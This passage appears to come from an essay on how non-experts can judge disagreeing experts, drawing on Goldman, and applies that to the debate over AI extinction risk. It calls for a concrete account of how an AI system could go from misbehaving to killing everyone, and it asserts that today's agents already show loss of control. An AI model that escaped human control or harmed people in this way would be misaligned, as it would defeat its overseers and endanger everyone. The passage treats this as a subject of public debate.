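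When both sides have something to gain, Goldman suggests watching how they argue. If one expert keeps answering objections and the other never replies, that is some evidence that the first has greater expertise, even for a listener who can't follow the details. He warns that smooth delivery is a poor guide because speakers can rehearse it. Venkatasubramanian asked what the extinction claims were based on, how likely they were to come true and how certain anyone could be. Advocates should answer him with a specific account of how an AI system would get from misbehaving to killing everyone, and at which points people could stop it. Sceptics should explain why the loss of control already visible in today's agents would not become more dangerous as the agents become more capable.
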